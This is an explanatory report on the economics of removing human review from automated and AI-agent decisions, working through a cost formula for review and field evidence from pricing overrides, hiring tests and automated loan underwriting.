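# Do firms gain from automating decisions without human review?

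## What removing human review means and how its payoff is calculated

Firms have used software for decades to set prices, screen job applicants, approve loans and reorder stock. More recently they have added AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or changing records. Under human review, a person checks the system's decision and can change or stop it before it takes effect. Under full automation, the system carries out its decision without that check. Review prevents some losses, but it also adds wage costs and delays decisions, and reviewers sometimes turn a right decision into a wrong one. A firm therefore gains from dropping review only if the wages, delays and reviewer errors it avoids outweigh the losses review would have prevented. These amounts are very different for a shopping recommendation and a bank transfer.

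### The arrangements a firm can choose

Under the strictest form of human review, no decision takes effect until a named person approves it. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published in 2020 by Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses the common label "human-in-the-loop" for this arrangement. Its example is a doctor who consults an AI system about possible diagnoses and then makes the final diagnosis.

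A looser arrangement lets the algorithm decide by default and gives staff discretion, meaning the authority to override the algorithm by replacing its decision with their own. Unlike an approval gate, which holds a decision back until someone acts, this arrangement lets the decision take effect unless someone overrides it. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, for instance, algorithms set the prices and managers' overrides accounted for about 7% of daily price observations, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

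In exception-based review, people see only the cases that the system or a rule flags. Handing such a case to a person is called an escalation. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests flagging actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as deleting data or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Cases that aren't flagged are fully automated.

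A firm can also check a sample of decisions after the fact. These decisions still count as fully automated because nobody reviewed them before they took effect. The audit can lead the firm to repair the system, and sometimes to reverse a decision, but it cannot prevent a decision from taking effect.

Finally, a firm can do without routine checks on individual decisions. The ride-hailing company Grab told PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and that a poor match does little or no harm, so it lets its model allocate trips without review and monitors the model's overall performance. Speed often makes human review impractical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites chat applications with millions of users as a case where keeping a person in the loop is impractical.

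With AI agents, firms usually mix these arrangements within one task. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve or step in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. CodeBuddy, a coding agent built and used by the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them. According to IMDA's case study, approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project. One approval can therefore cover many later actions that nobody reviews.

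### Replacing workers is a separate choice

Removing human review and cutting staff are separate decisions. At Tencent, some of the agent's actions need no approval, but the engineers still have their jobs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to reorganise as a "sandwich", in which people set the aim, machines do the work, and people verify the result. Such a firm may employ far fewer people to produce the work and still check all of it.

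Automating decisions and removing human review bring different savings. Suppose a firm replaces fifty claims clerks with a system and keeps five people to check its decisions. It saves fifty salaries, less the cost of the system and the checkers. None of that saving comes from removing review. Letting the five checkers go as well would save five more salaries but expose the firm to every error they used to catch. Readers can't tell from a headline about layoffs whether a firm has taken that last step, and a firm that takes both steps at once will struggle to work out which one was profitable.

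### The value of reviewing one decision

The net value of reviewing a single decision is

**e·k·L − (1−e)·w·H − c**

where

- *e* is the system's error rate,
- *k* is the share of errors the reviewer catches,
- *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, over and above what it costs to put a caught one right,
- *w* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes,
- *H* is the loss from each such change,
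- *c* is the cost of the review, including delay.

If the result is positive, review pays. If it is negative, the firm does better without it.

Manufacturers worked out a simpler version of this formula long ago. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the "all or none" rule of the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming, which says that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every incoming part or none. Inspecting every part is cheaper when the defect rate exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of the repair that a bad part causes. The formula above reduces to this rule when the inspector is perfect (*k* = 1 and *w* = 0).

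Reviewers of AI decisions make mistakes, so the formula needs *k* and *w*. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that firms separately record the machine errors reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change, and the cases they escalate. The first three counts are enough to estimate *k* and *w*. The two tend to rise and fall together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, and in such tasks a more suspicious observer generally catches more real signals but also raises more false alarms.

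For example, if *e* is 2%, *k* 60%, *L* $200, *w* 3%, *H* $40 and *c* $1.50, catching errors saves 0.02 × 0.60 × $200 = $2.40 per decision. Wrong changes cost 0.98 × 0.03 × $40, or about $1.18, and the review itself costs $1.50. Review therefore loses about $0.28 per decision, which the firm would save by removing it.

In a month of 10,000 decisions, the system makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 120 of them, saving $24,000, but also changes 294 correct decisions to wrong ones, which costs $11,760. The reviewing itself costs $15,000. This reviewer leaves 97% of correct decisions alone, but correct decisions so outnumber errors that about seven in ten of the reviewer's changes make the outcome worse.

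The margin is small, though. Review would break even if an uncaught error cost $223 instead of $200, or if the reviewer caught 67% of errors instead of 60%.

The cost of review also varies widely with the work. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on professional tasks, expert graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of work, at a cost of $86. With the same *e* and *k* as above and no wrong changes, an uncaught error would have to cost more than about $7,200 for a review at that price to save money.

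Deming's all-or-none result also assumes that parts can't be told apart before inspection. Decisions often can be, and then reviewing some of them can beat reviewing all or none. Suppose the system in the example can flag 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions, and those 1,000 contain 120 of the 200 errors. Reviewing a flagged decision gains about $11.84, while reviewing an unflagged one loses about $1.62. Exception-based review, which covers only the flagged decisions, therefore earns the firm about $11,800 a month, while reviewing everything loses $2,760. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves more generally that, with a limited review budget, the best policy is to escalate the cases with the largest expected saving, counting the reviewer's own mistakes, and stop when the saving reaches zero.

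A flag's value depends on the information it gives the reviewer. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews for the US food-benefit programme, where caseworkers make the decisions and a reviewer can check a case before payment. Some errors are the caseworkers' own, and others arise because an applicant left something out. A risk score identifies which case to open, while an AI flag identifies the specific figure that looks wrong. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking one part of a case without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, and that checking a flag takes five minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores with flags. Flags of this kind remain largely unproven on real benefit files, and they cannot identify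 income that an applicant never disclosed.

### When one error is very large

If one error in 1,000 in the plain example cost $100,000, while the rest still cost $200, the average *L* would rise to about $300. With nothing else changed, caught errors would be worth about $3.60 per decision, and review would gain about $0.92 per decision instead of losing $0.28. The $100,000 error is a tail loss, a rare loss large enough to outweigh many small gains.

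At 10,000 decisions a month, the system makes 200 errors, and the large error occurs about once every five months. A firm that drops review has roughly a 55% chance of avoiding it for three months and a 30% chance of avoiding it for six. In each month without a large error, the firm's accounts show a saving of $2,760. Over five months that adds up to $13,800, but the reviewer would have prevented an average of $60,000 in large losses. A manager could therefore correctly report savings for a while even though the policy loses money on average.

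In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives a similar gap for individual workers who check AI drafts. In his example, a worker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra mistakes.

Checking every decision for a while and then stopping works for ordinary errors but is impractical for rare, large ones. Lijo notes that showing an error rate to be below some threshold, with 95% confidence, takes about three divided by that threshold in clean audits. In his example, a threshold of 0.85% requires 352 drafts, all checked and all clean. The large error here occurs once in 50,000 decisions, and ruling out that rate would take about 150,000 clean audits, or fifteen months of the firm's entire output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)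 recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. That seems sensible for the errors a trial can reveal, but a few hundred good results provide almost no evidence about rare, large errors.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches large errors as often as small ones. If reviewers miss all the large ones, review doesn't reduce the tail loss, so the tail loss gives the firm no reason to pay for it. Even when review does reduce the tail loss, the firm may not need to review every decision. With the flags described above, it would still lose about $1.09 by reviewing an unflagged decision, provided large errors are no more likely than small ones to escape the flags.

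*L* includes only the loss the firm bears. Catalini and colleagues argue that skipping verification can be rational for a firm because others bear part of the tail risk. A firm can therefore gain from full automation even when its customers lose more than it gains.

### Rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is approval without real examination. In the formula, *k* falls while *c* stays the same, because the firm still pays the reviewer and waits for the answer. If the reviewer approves everything, *k* and *w* are both zero and review loses $1.50 per decision. Even a partial decline can make review a loss. In the version of the example with the tail loss, a reviewer who catches half as many errors and wrongly changes half as many correct decisions turns the gain of $0.92 into a loss of about $0.29.

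There are good reasons to expect *k* to fall. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to approval fatigue from repeated prompts, automation bias (accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong), and loss of skill in people who no longer do the work themselves.

Better systems can make reviewers less likely to catch each error, because people miss rare things more often. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that it has been hard to reduce. As *e* falls, *k* is therefore likely to fall too, and the value of review shrinks faster than the error rate alone would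 suggest.

Attention recovers after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper treats them as suggestive.

Outside the laboratory, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approvals rose, their comments per review fell by 22%, and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That looks like less scrutiny at a higher *c*. But the study did not measure code quality over time, and if the agents' code improved, some of the extra trust was deserved.

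The rate at which reviewers override the system is similarly ambiguous. IMDA suggests that firms track it because a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but a low rate may also mean that the system is good. Firms can distinguish the two by planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. About a quarter of the ratings they saw were planted errors, and they would probably have caught a smaller share if errors had been rarer.

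If a firm's reviewers approve decisions without checking them, its current review process is worthless, but a different one might still be useful. The firm can drop the review, or it can try to raise *k* by sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases.

### Which evidence informs which term

No single kind of study measures all six quantities.

| Kind of evidence | What it informs |
|---|---|
| Field experiments that block managers' overrides | The gain from caught errors minus the loss from wrong changes, before *c* |
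| Outcomes of hiring and lending decisions | *e*, and *k* and *w* where people departed from the algorithm |
| Trials of AI agents that deal with people directly | *e* without review, and the ordinary size of *L* |
| Expert grading of unsupervised AI work | *e*, and *c* through the time that grading takes |
| Research on software delivery | *c*, mainly as delay, and *k* through failures after release |
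| Losses in automated pricing, home buying and trading | The tail of *L* |
| Reversed staff cuts and over-automated car plants | *e* and *L*, mixed with the effects of replacing workers |
| Industries that have long run without review | How *e*·*L* compares with *c* where full automation lasted |
| Court rulings | The part of *L* that the firm must pay |
| Surveys and usage data | How often firms review, with indirect signs of *k* |
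| Company-level returns | The net result of everything a firm changed at once |

Selection bias, which arises when the cases or firms observed differ from those not observed, affects some of these much more than others. It is worst for reported losses, because a $100,000 error may reach a court or a newspaper, while a firm that dropped review and never had a large error has nothing to report. Reported losses can show how large *L* gets, but estimating how often it gets that large also requires counting the decisions where nothing went wrong.

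## Field experiments on managers who override pricing and stock algorithms

A firm can avoid much of this selection bias by running an experiment. Managers propose overrides as usual, but the firm applies them to only a random part of its products or stores. The difference in profit between the two groups measures the value of the overrides, before the managers' pay. A car-parts chain and the fashion retailer Zalando have both run such experiments. Overrides lost money on average at the car-parts chain and made no clear difference to profit at Zalando. At both firms, some kinds of override were well worth keeping.

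### Ignoring overrides at random

The car-parts chain uses software that flags slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. Its merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what the stores stock, can refuse a removal, and they refused more than half, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The chain ran a 12-month trial to find out whether the merchants were being stubborn or had information the software lacked. For each product, it followed the software's recommendations in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the other 85%.

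Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* that the overrides cut profitability by 5.77% on average. This figure covers only the flagged products, which were already weak sellers, not the chain's whole profit. The merchants' overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, which are new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. This difference by product age is better supported than the average loss, which is often significant only at the 10% level in the study's robustness checks, while the growth-stage gain is significant at the 1% level in all of them.

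Each week, Zalando's pricing algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. It then picks the discount, between 0% and 70%, that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after a slice of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can discount a product further but can't raise its price. Any discount they choose applies in every country. Pricing managers then approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discount suits the country. Overridden prices account for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

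Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments at Zalando. The first lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, it included only overrides ranked in the lower half by predicted margin, and Zalando blocked them for a random part of the range without telling the category managers. The second lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. Both experiments randomised whole clusters of similar products, so that shoppers switching from one pair of boots to a similar pair would distort the comparison less.

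| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (lower-ranked overrides only) | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, whole range | −0.3% | −5.5% | −3.7% (n.s.) | −3.6% (n.s.) |
| Second experiment, overridden products | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (n.s.) |
| Overridden products, lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (n.s.) |
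| Overridden products, higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

The 237% gain is measured from a small base. In the first experiment, the managers' prices lost money on one half of the products and made money on the other. These losses and profits partly cancelled, so a given gain in euros becomes a large percentage.

In the second experiment, the fall in revenue was statistically significant only among the products that managers had overridden. The effect on those products' profit was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 29% to a gain of about 4%, so blocking all overrides might have reduced their profit substantially and is unlikely to have raised it much. These products bring in so little of Zalando's profit that even a 29% loss on them would reduce the company's total profit by only about 2%.

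### Sorting good overrides from bad

For each proposed override, Zalando predicts the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, then ranks the overrides by the difference. The company's own tools predict that overrides near the bottom will do badly compared with keeping the algorithm's price.

Zalando's algorithm is designed to maximise profit within limits. The company caps the discount and how far a price can move from one week to the next, because a demand forecast can be badly wrong and an unconstrained optimiser would still use it to set prices. Managers can exceed these caps, and Huelden and colleagues think this explains the good overrides. In these cases, the forecast supports a deeper discount than the caps allow, and a manager who knows the product independently chooses a deeper discount too. If only the manager wants the discount, a more likely explanation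 is overconfidence, or a price that makes sense in one country but not in the others.

The ranking separated better overrides from worse ones in both experiments. In the first, the profit gain from blocking was 58% smaller for higher-ranked overrides than for lower-ranked ones. In the second, blocking the higher-ranked half cut profit by 32%. Based on the second experiment's point estimates, blocking only the lower-ranked half would have raised profit on overridden products by roughly 5%, while blocking all overrides lowered it by 13%.

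That 5% is uncertain because it depends on the +11% for the lower half, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the gain from blocking much the same part of the ranking was 237%. Part of the difference is that managers had cut prices more deeply in the first experiment, where removing their discounts raised prices by 30%, compared with 14% in the later one. A firm that copies the method can reasonably expect the ranking to show where blocking overrides helps, but these results don't justify budgeting for a particular gain.

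A firm can also sort cases by type before anyone proposes an override. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tried this at a US metals retailer whose salespeople set a price for every quote. They built a statistical model of each salesperson from that person's past prices, using facts such as metal cost, order size and the client's identity. The model reproduces the salesperson's habits without the variation from one day or phone call to the next, and doesn't look for the best price.

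For eight business days, a retailer showed salespeople the price from a model of their own pricing on a random share of more than 2,000 quotes. Profit on those quotes was 11% higher than on the rest, or $10.95 more per product line. The salespeople could still charge what they liked, so the trial tested only the effect of advice.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer had to estimate the effect of full automation by simulation. Using the model's price on every quote was 4.9% more profitable than using the salespeople's own prices. A hybrid, in which a second model assigned each quote to either the pricing model or the salesperson, depending on which it expected to do better, was 7.8% more profitable than the salespeople's prices. The quotes it left to people tended to be more complicated, with more items or with metal that needed processing. Having people price those quotes added a little under 3%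 to the profit from full automation, and that gain would have to cover the cost of their time. The 4.9% and 7.8% figures depend on an estimate of how clients would have reacted to prices they never saw.

### Letting managers change the inputs

A merchant who refuses to remove a product overrides the software's output, but managers can instead correct its inputs. In a later trial at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the demand forecast, and an inventory algorithm then did the remaining calculations. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that profitability rose by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

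That is nearly the opposite of the 2020 result, and new products are unlikely to explain it. The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues lists 17,476 products, of which only 521 were in their growth stage. If those 521 were about as profitable on average as the others, their profit would have had to rise by around 165% to produce the whole gain. Merchants therefore probably improved results on established products too, where the earlier overrides had done harm.

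A plausible reason is that people and software then each do the part they are better at. A merchant may know that a part will sell better than its history suggests, but be much worse at working out which of a few thousand stores should carry it. Changing the forecast lets the merchant apply that knowledge while the algorithm selects the stores. However, the trials differ in other ways, and neither directly compares the two forms of discretion.

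In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) found that the benefit of human judgement in forecasting depends on how a firm combines it with the model. In their study, training a model on people's judgements gave more accurate forecasts than letting people adjust its output. Using workers' judgements in the model may also make them more cooperative. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, Kawaguchi found that workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but were more willing once it used their own forecasts.

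### Private information

The good overrides may come from managers knowing things the system doesn't. If so, overrides should help most where the system has little data, and the growth-stage result fits that. While a car is under warranty, its replacement parts go through dealerships, so an independent chain has little sales history for new parts. The parts manufacturers supply the dealers and see the early demand. Merchants said in interviews that they hear about it from their suppliers all the time.

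Choi and three colleagues found a similar pattern in stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, which they describe in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. Managers were more likely to override the model on brand-new parts and parts with volatile demand, and their judgement improved stocking decisions in those cases. The study analysed company records without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the trials.

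Human review doesn't always help more when demand is volatile. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on demand forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People improved the machine's forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. Perhaps people help with volatile demand only when they know what is causing it, as a merchant who has spoken to a supplier might, and not when they have only the sales data the algorithm already uses.

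Private information also can't explain how often managers override. In the product category that Choi and colleagues studied, managers overrode 48% of recommendations. They probably shouldn't have made nearly four in five of those overrides, which amounted to 38% of all decisions. In another 10% of decisions, they accepted a recommendation they could have improved, so they caught only about half of the model's mistakes. Overriding could still make the firm money overall, but only if the average good override gained much more than the average bad one lost. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four company case studies, advised firms to limit manual adjustments to their forecasts.

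### Habit, bias and incentives

At the fashion chain Zara, software recommends markdowns for the clearance sales and a manager in each country makes the decision. A pilot in 2008 raised revenue by almost 6%, yet after the full launch in 2010 managers often ignored the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, trace this to the managers' earlier rule of thumb, which was based on how soon the stock would run out, whereas the software maximised revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week needed to clear the stock, and 6.8% more likely for each extra price they had to set. Franchise managers with more prices to set seemed, if anything, slightly more likely to follow the software.

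Zara then changed the screen to show managers the revenue figure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect. After Zara added a reference point to judge the figure against, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. The study gives better evidence on why managers departed from the recommendations than on what each departure cost. Still, private information is unlikely to explain the decisions that changed when Zara added the reference point.

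Managers can also do harm when their pay rewards good decisions. In late 2018 a Chinese pharmacy chain let managers at ten stores, who earned commission on their store's revenue, set the prices of 48 non-prescription drugs within fixed ranges. Until then, a head-office team using revenue-management tools had set these prices. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that the managers changed little for two months and then raised the prices of expensive drugs by 5.7%. Sales of those drugs fell by 7.5% and revenue fell as well, which reduced the managers' commission.

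The study's estimate of a 28.7% revenue loss is doubtful, because a 5.7% price rise and a 7.5% fall in sales together imply a loss of only about 2%. Other reasons for caution are that the chain chose the stores itself and that the researchers compared the 48 drugs with similar ones in the same stores. The differences between managers are more informative. Those with long service made no significant price changes, while less experienced managers raised prices and lost sales. In laboratory follow-ups, participants who had to click to see information about demand raised prices more than those who had it in front of them. The managers seem to have focused on the price, which they could see, and thought too little about the customers a higher price would put off.

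The clearest evidence on incentives comes from a retailer studied by Choi and colleagues, which supplies both its own stores and independently owned ones. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but 37% of their overrides reduced the stock at independent stores, compared with only 7% at company stores. The managers said that independent owners seem more careful with cash and see the model as a sales ploy. Managers went along with these owners, which left the stores without products that would probably have sold.

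Each of the three explanations seems to apply to at least some managers, and they call for different responses. A contract that lets the independent owner return unsold parts, or pay only after selling them, would relieve the pressure on the merchants. It would not help the pharmacy managers, whose incentives were already fine. At Zalando, discounts are uniform across countries partly because a product category contains about 39,000 products on average, and nobody can price each one separately for every country. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices began to vary more between countries.

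### When a competitor reacts

None of these trials shows what happens once rivals adapt to a firm that has given up the power to override its algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a laboratory with 300 participants. Two sellers repeatedly chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and customers bought from the cheaper one if its price was 4 or less. One group set their own prices. Another could outsource pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, with no way to intervene. A third could take the algorithm's price as a recommendation and override it in any round.

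The algorithm followed a collusive strategy. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did, dropped to 1 if the other seller undercut it, and returned to 4 once both had charged 1. About 82% of participants adopted the algorithm when they could override it, compared with 53% when they couldn't.

Overriding the algorithm reduced sellers' earnings. Each seller earned 120 units a round when both outsourced pricing to the algorithm, but only about 69 when both received recommendations they could override. Participants undercut the recommended price of 4, and when the algorithm recommended 1 they often charged more, which delayed the return to 4.

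Human rivals could exploit sellers who outsourced pricing to the algorithm. On average, these sellers earned 57 units a round against a human rival, who earned 95. In 44 of the 127 such markets, the rival worked out the algorithm's rule, undercut it, waited out the punishment and repeated the cycle. Those rivals would have earned more by cooperating, so Normann and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a wish to earn more than the other seller. The outsourcing sellers they targeted earned about 21 units a round, compared with 90 in markets without such cycles, and could not respond before the game ended.

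The 120 units of profit are a poor forecast for most firms, because they came from price fixing at customers' expense and appeared only when both sellers gave up control. Participants also chose whether to use the algorithm, so the sellers being compared may have differed in other ways. By the final game, the average market price was about 3.1 with no algorithm, 2.7 with outsourcing and 2.2 with recommendations, so the option of using a collusive algorithm had made the market more competitive.

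### Short trials, price limits and rare disasters

Zalando's first experiment lasted two weeks, which is a short time in fashion. When the company blocked overrides, sales of the affected products fell by 65%, and the unsold clothes were still in stock when the experiment ended. Some would have sold later at a decent price. Others would have needed a deeper discount after the season, and category managers sometimes cut prices early because they see too much stock building up. The profit figure leaves out these later sales and discounts, so it probably overstates the benefit of blocking overrides. The 12-month car-parts trial is much better in this respect, although a typical shop in that industry takes about a year to sell its stock.

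Short trials, such as one lasting 13 days, also can't show how overrides affect the algorithm itself. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Cohen and co-authors in which a manager's override changes the sales data from which the algorithm learns. An override that loses money today might still give the algorithm useful data about customers, or it might mislead it.

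The algorithms in these trials were also mature, and people had set limits on them in advance. Zalando's could not change a price very much in a week. The car-parts software could at worst take a slow-selling product off a shelf. Removing a manager's override from a system like that is fairly safe, and the results provide little evidence about a new algorithm without those limits.

The trials also provide little evidence about disasters like the repricing accidents that have hit online sellers. Zalando's second experiment covered some five million combinations of product and country, enough to catch almost any error that strikes products independently. But a fault in the forecast or the optimiser would hit thousands of products on the same day, so the effective sample size for such faults is closer to the experiment's 13 days than to five million. Thirteen days without an accident can rule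 out, with 95% confidence, only a fault that strikes about one day in five or more often.

Zalando's category managers could only lower the algorithm's prices, so they could not have corrected a price that was far too low, which is the worst kind of pricing accident. Even a much longer trial would therefore not have shown overrides preventing one.

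## Evidence from hiring and lending decisions

An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and a lender never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. This is called the selective-labels problem, because the firm observes the outcome, or label, only for the people it approved. When Zalando blocked a manager's discount, by contrast, it could see within days how the product sold without it.

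Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and an algorithm would have approved a different 600, with 450 people on both lists. Of those 450, 5% default. Of the 150 only the officers approved, 8% default, so the officers' overall default rate is 5.75%. The lender has no repayment records for the 150 only the algorithm would have approved. If it assumes they would have defaulted at 5%, like approved borrowers with similar files, the algorithm's rate is 5% and the officers look worse. But the officers may have rejected those people for good reasons that aren't in the files. If 20% of them would have defaulted, the algorithm's true rate would be 8.75%.

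A firm's records show how an override turned out when it led to a hire or a loan, but not when it led to a rejection. Studies also differ in what they can prove, because some compare people with full automation, while others compare them with a crude price list or with colleagues who had less discretion.

### Hiring against a test score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, which rates each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked. The main outcome was how long workers stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

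The firms introduced the hiring test one location at a time, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it, across nearly 266,000 hires. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Managers received the score as advice, so this result doesn't measure the effect of taking the decision away from them.

Hoffman and colleagues counted what they call exceptions. A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Some managers have few green applicants to choose from, so the researchers divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible given the applicants and the number of jobs to fill. A manager who followed the colours strictly would score 0%, and one who hired the red applicants first would score 100%. The average was 22%.

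Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Across the 445 managers who hired with the test, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. By the study's estimate, a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep workers about 15% longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th percentile).

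The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants said no. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where refusals are less likely to explain the exceptions. Managers might also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, but at the six firms that recorded output per hour, the exceptions did not increase it.

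To estimate the missing outcomes, the study used applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though this estimate is noisy. The evidence was clearer for greens and yellows passed over for reds, who stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the reds. This method only partly solves the problem, because people who are still available months later, and whom a manager then hires, aren't a random sample of the rejected.

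None of the 15 firms hired strictly by the test, so the study compares more discretion with less and has no data on full automation. It makes a good case for capping exceptions, particularly for managers who make many. Some exceptions may still have been worth making. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs.

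### Machines that choose whom to interview

Selective labels also affect what an algorithm can learn. If recruiters never interview graduates of lesser-known colleges, an algorithm trained on their records can't learn that some of those graduates would do well. It can learn this if the recruiters are inconsistent and interview a few. Cowgill (2020) models this formally in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. In the model, an algorithm can remove the bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it repeats the bias or makes it worse.

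Cowgill then ran a field experiment on résumé screening for white-collar jobs. Candidates chosen by the machine were 14% more likely than those chosen by people to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. The design deals with selective labels directly because the employer interviewed people its own screeners might have rejected and saw how they did. However, the experiment tested full automation of only one early step. People still conducted the interviews and made the offers, so a bad choice by the machine usually led to a wasted interview rather than a bad hire.

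A newer field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tracked whether applicants found work after an AI tool and human recruiters had assessed them. The AI's assessments were substantially better than the recruiters' at predicting who would later be employed. Tracking applicants across employers captures some outcomes that a single employer can't observe. However, finding work somewhere is only a rough measure of being good at a particular job, and better predictions don't necessarily lead to more profitable decisions.

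### Human and automated underwriting

The most direct test of full automation comes from one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report in *Rise of the Machines* that the lender randomly sent half of its loan applications to human underwriters and half to an automated underwriting system that made decisions alone. The experiment covered about two million applications from some 4,000 dealerships and led to around 140,000 loans.

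The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%. They carried interest rates 0.44 points higher and were 1.6 points less likely to default. Jansen and colleagues calculate profit from the payments on each loan and exclude underwriters' pay, so any saving on wages would be additional. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to forecast their profit, but the gap was almost as large, at 2.5 points, among the roughly 18,900 loans whose full term had passed.

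The better-performing system was simple. According to the study's online appendix, it was an equation from a regression on past defaults, while the underwriters used guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers.

Much of the difference seems to come from incentives. The lender bids against others for each loan, and its underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed (Indarte 2021, *Rise of the Machines*, discussion slides on the study). High-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value had to pay a higher rate, which made the bid harder to win. Underwriters approved a cluster of risky loans just under 125%. In this group, the machine's loans were 8 points less likely to have defaulted after three years, and its profit advantage grew to 7.5 points.

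People also did worse on complex loans, meaning those where default is hard to predict. This counts against the common advice to automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to a person. Indarte suggests that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, so the incentive problem could explain this result too. Either way, the lender could have tried changing the underwriters' pay before replacing their judgement.

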